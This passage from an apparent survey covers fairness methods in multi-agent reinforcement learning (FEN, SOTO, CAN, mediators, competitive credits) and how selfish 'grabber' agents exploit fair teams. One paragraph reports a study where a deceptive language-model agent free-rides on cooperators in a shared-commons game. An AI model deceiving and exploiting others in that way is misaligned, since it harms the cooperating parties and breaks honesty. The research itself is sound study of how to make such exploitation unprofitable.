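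Sharing did not reduce the total collected in Jiang and Lu's second game, Matthew, in which agents grow as they collect items. Agents collected 830 items with FEN and 791 as independent learners, and the poorest agent got 79 items with FEN and 1 without it. When Jiang and Lu replaced FEN's three fairness sub-policies with random movement, the total was 834 and the poorest agent got 66. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing when to stop collecting, and less from what an agent does in the meantime.

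Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that FEN assumes equal access to resources. Their method, SOTO, maximises a welfare function φ of the expected payoffs directly:

$$\max_\theta\ \phi\big(J_1(\theta), \dots, J_D(\theta)\big), \qquad J_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{k,t}\Big]$$

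Here θ denotes the agents' policies, and $J_k$ is the expected payoff of user *k*, who may be an agent or someone the agents serve. Training weights each user's gain or loss from an action by the slope of φ. With the Gini weights above, an action that gives the poorest user 1 and takes 2 from the richest has a weighted value of 1/2 − 2/16 = +0.375, so training makes it more likely.

Each agent has a self-oriented network, which learns to maximise the agent's own reward, and a team-oriented network, which receives the first network's suggestion and the neighbours' payoffs. Early in training the agent mostly follows the self-oriented network, because it must learn how to get a resource before it can usefully share it. The probability of following that network falls steadily and reaches zero halfway through training.

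In Matthew, SOTO with the Gini function achieved a higher total and a more even distribution than FEN. With nine agents each controlling the traffic light at one junction, it produced the shortest waiting times, while FEN's training diverged. In job scheduling, however, versions with a central critic shared more evenly than SOTO, but they didn't scale to the larger game.

SOTO applies φ to expected payoffs, so it scores equal chances the same as equal amounts. Drawing one permanent winner at random gives every agent an expected 25 units and scores 23.4, the same as rotation. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead maximise the average welfare of the payoffs that actually result. With the geometric mean as the welfare function, the permanent winner's 100, 0, 0, 0 scores 0 and rotation scores 25. They prove that even an approximately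 optimal policy is intractable to compute in general, though their adapted Q-learning did well in experiments.

### One grabber among fair agents

As Kumar and Yeoh point out, methods like these assume that agents will give up some of their own reward for the group. The independent researcher Can Savcı tested in *Learning to Contest* what happens when one agent won't. Six agents play 100 steps, and in each step every agent either claims one unit or yields. If *m* agents claim, each claimant receives

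$$g(m) = \begin{cases} 1 & m = 1 \\ (1-c)/m & m \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

and if nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent with the least so far. The number *c* is the fraction that a conflict wastes. At *c* = 0 the claimants split the whole unit, and at *c* = 1 a conflict destroys it.

Suppose one selfish agent, a grabber, claims the unit, and the worst-off fair agent considers contesting it.

1. If the fair agent yields, the grabber is the only claimant. It gets 1 and the fair agent gets 0.
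2. If the fair agent contests, there are two claimants, and each gets (1 − *c*)/2.
3. For any *c* below 1, that is more than 0, so the fair agent gains by contesting, and the grabber loses.
4. At *c* = 1, the fair agent gets 0 either way. Contesting only destroys the unit.

Savcı credits the analysis of the all-or-nothing case to an earlier manuscript, Savcı's *On the exploitability of fair multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which proposed a need-based controller as the remedy. Neither work appears to have been independently replicated.

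When *c* = 0, all agents can always claim without waste. Each gets a sixth, and a grabber has no advantage. A lottery gives the same result on average, so agents at a charger that settles conflicts by lot can protect themselves by always claiming. Grabbers become a problem when conflicts cause waste, because a good team then avoids conflicts by having most agents yield most of the time. A team that always contests wastes *c* in every step, even without a grabber.

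Savcı's own method, CAN, trains a policy to tell these situations apart. Each agent observes every agent's total so far, the distance of that total from the average and the minimum, and the number of claims each agent has made. An attention network combines this information, and training rewards the fair agents for a high average and a small spread among themselves. In the main version, the team trains repeatedly against a growing collection of grabbers, each of which learned to exploit an earlier version of the team.

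Savcı tests a team by freezing it and training a new grabber against it. The free-ride factor is the grabber's share of everything delivered, divided by its fair share. It is 1 if the grabber gains no advantage and 6 if it takes everything.

| Method | Efficiency without a grabber | Free-ride factor with one |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Gini | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| FEN | 0.68–0.98 | 3.0–6.0 |
| SOTO | 1 − *c* | 1.0 |
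| CAN | 0.98 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Worst-off-first controller | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The ranges cover values of *c* from 0.3 to 0.9. The Gini agents learned to yield, so a single grabber took every unit. The SOTO agents all learned to claim in every step, which leaves a grabber no advantage but delivers only a tenth of the resource at *c* = 0.9. The FEN agents learned to yield in some runs and to claim in every step in others. CAN kept 83% to 96% of the resource in use even with a grabber present. The controller does best because it ignores claims, which works here because every unit is worth the same to every agent. If needs differed, the controller would need agents to report theirs.

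The Gini agents' perfect efficiency depends on a built-in rule that acts as a small allocator, giving unclaimed units to the worst-off agents first. Without this rule, a team that always yields would leave a charger idle. Savcı states that the claim to need no central allocator applies only to steps in which at least one agent claims a unit. Some of CAN's efficiency may also come from the rule for unclaimed units.

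### Committed grabbers and large teams

The grabbers that learned against CAN claimed almost nothing for the first three quarters of the episode, then claimed in about 65% of the steps in the last quarter, when little time remained for the team to punish them. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar end-game effect. In its setup, a program picks which agent moves first based on past payoffs, and selfish leaders learn to act fairly in all but the final states.

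A committed grabber, which claims no matter what the team does, takes far more. The table shows the free-ride factor against whichever grabber did better, trained or committed. For this test, Savcı trained the older methods against grabbers in the same way as CAN.

| Method | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.7 | *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Gini | 1.60 | 2.04 | 2.88 | 4.76 |
| FEN | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.78 | 4.07 |
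| SOTO | 1.55 | 2.02 | 2.50 | 4.26 |
| CAN | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

FEN had low factors but was very wasteful, with an efficiency between 0.37 and 0.70 without a grabber. CAN has the lowest factor among the efficient methods, but its lead is small at *c* = 0.9, where contesting earns a fair agent only 0.05. At that value of *c*, a grabber that doesn't respond to punishment takes nearly four times its fair share.

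At *c* = 1, contesting earns nothing in any single step, but the threat of it can still deter overclaiming over many steps. Savcı found that simple scripted rules, which track how often each agent claims and contest any that claim too much, held trained grabbers to their fair share without wasting anything. Punishing doesn't reduce the punisher's reward there, because a contested unit is lost anyway. The learned policies punished less reliably and left a gap of a factor of about 1.8.

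A single grabber is also hard to detect in a large team. Savcı ran the policy trained with six agents in larger teams. With one grabber and *c* = 0.9, the factor was about 9 in a team of 24 and 20 in a team of 48, where the fair agents hardly reacted for the first 30 steps. One agent in 48 barely changes any average over the team. Adding a signal that identifies the most suspicious agent cut the factors to 4.6 and 6.9. When one in six agents was a grabber at every team size, the original policy did better in larger teams, and the factor fell from 2.5 to 1.5.

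Even quick detection leaves a large loss. If the team takes *L* of *T* steps to react, the grabber collects *L* whole units first, and Savcı estimates its factor as

$$\rho \approx \frac{N L}{L + (T-L)(1-c)}$$

With 48 agents, 100 steps and *c* = 0.9, a delay of two steps gives a factor of about 8.

Groups of grabbers looked easier to handle than single ones, with factors close to 1. This is partly because three grabbers among six agents can't have a factor above 2, since their fair share is already half of the total. The defence depends on the tie-breaking rule. In a variant where the richest claimant wins every conflict, a poor agent gains nothing by contesting, and the factor against CAN was about 5.5.

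### Making selfishness unprofitable

Language-model agents can be exploited in the same way. In a game from *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents share a commons that someone has to keep clean. One deceptive agent among three cooperators earned 5.43 more per round than they did. Letting the agents talk raised the group's total from 10.18 to 11.27, but the cooperators also did more of the cleaning.

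One remedy is a mediator that agents can choose to let act for them. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), three agents each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all three. A mediator that always contributes for its members invites free-riding. If two agents join, the third gets 4/3 by staying out, more than the net 1 it would earn by joining. If the mediator instead contributes with probability 0.75 when it has only two members, the third agent earns 1 on average by staying out and so gains nothing from it. This deterrent leaves the two members with only 0.25 each on average if the third does stay out. In training, all three agents learned to join.

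A designer can also charge agents for each win. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues) combines a lottery with artificial credits. Each agent starts with as many credits as its fair share of the rounds, so an agent with a quarter share of 100 rounds gets 25. In each round, a lottery picks a winner from the agents that ask for the resource. If *k* agents asked, the winner pays 8/3 × *k*/(*k* + 1) credits, which is 1.33 if it was the only one and 2.13 if there were four. An agent that runs out of credits can't ask again, so an agent that starts with 25 can win at most 19 of the 100 rounds, even if it asks in every round until its credits run out.

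Over many rounds, an agent that asks only when its need is in its top share gets at least 62.5% of its ideal utility whatever the others do, close to the 63% that no rule can exceed. Lin and colleagues add that worst-off-first has no equilibrium in which every agent follows a fixed strategy, so its results among selfish agents are harder to predict. In their lottery, raising the prices by about 2% makes the top-share strategy an equilibrium when all shares are equal, but lowers the guarantee to about 61%.

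Credits work badly when four agents want every unit. At up to 2.13 credits per win, the agents would run out after about half the rounds, and the remaining units would go to nobody. Worst-off-first always allocates a unit if someone asks for it.
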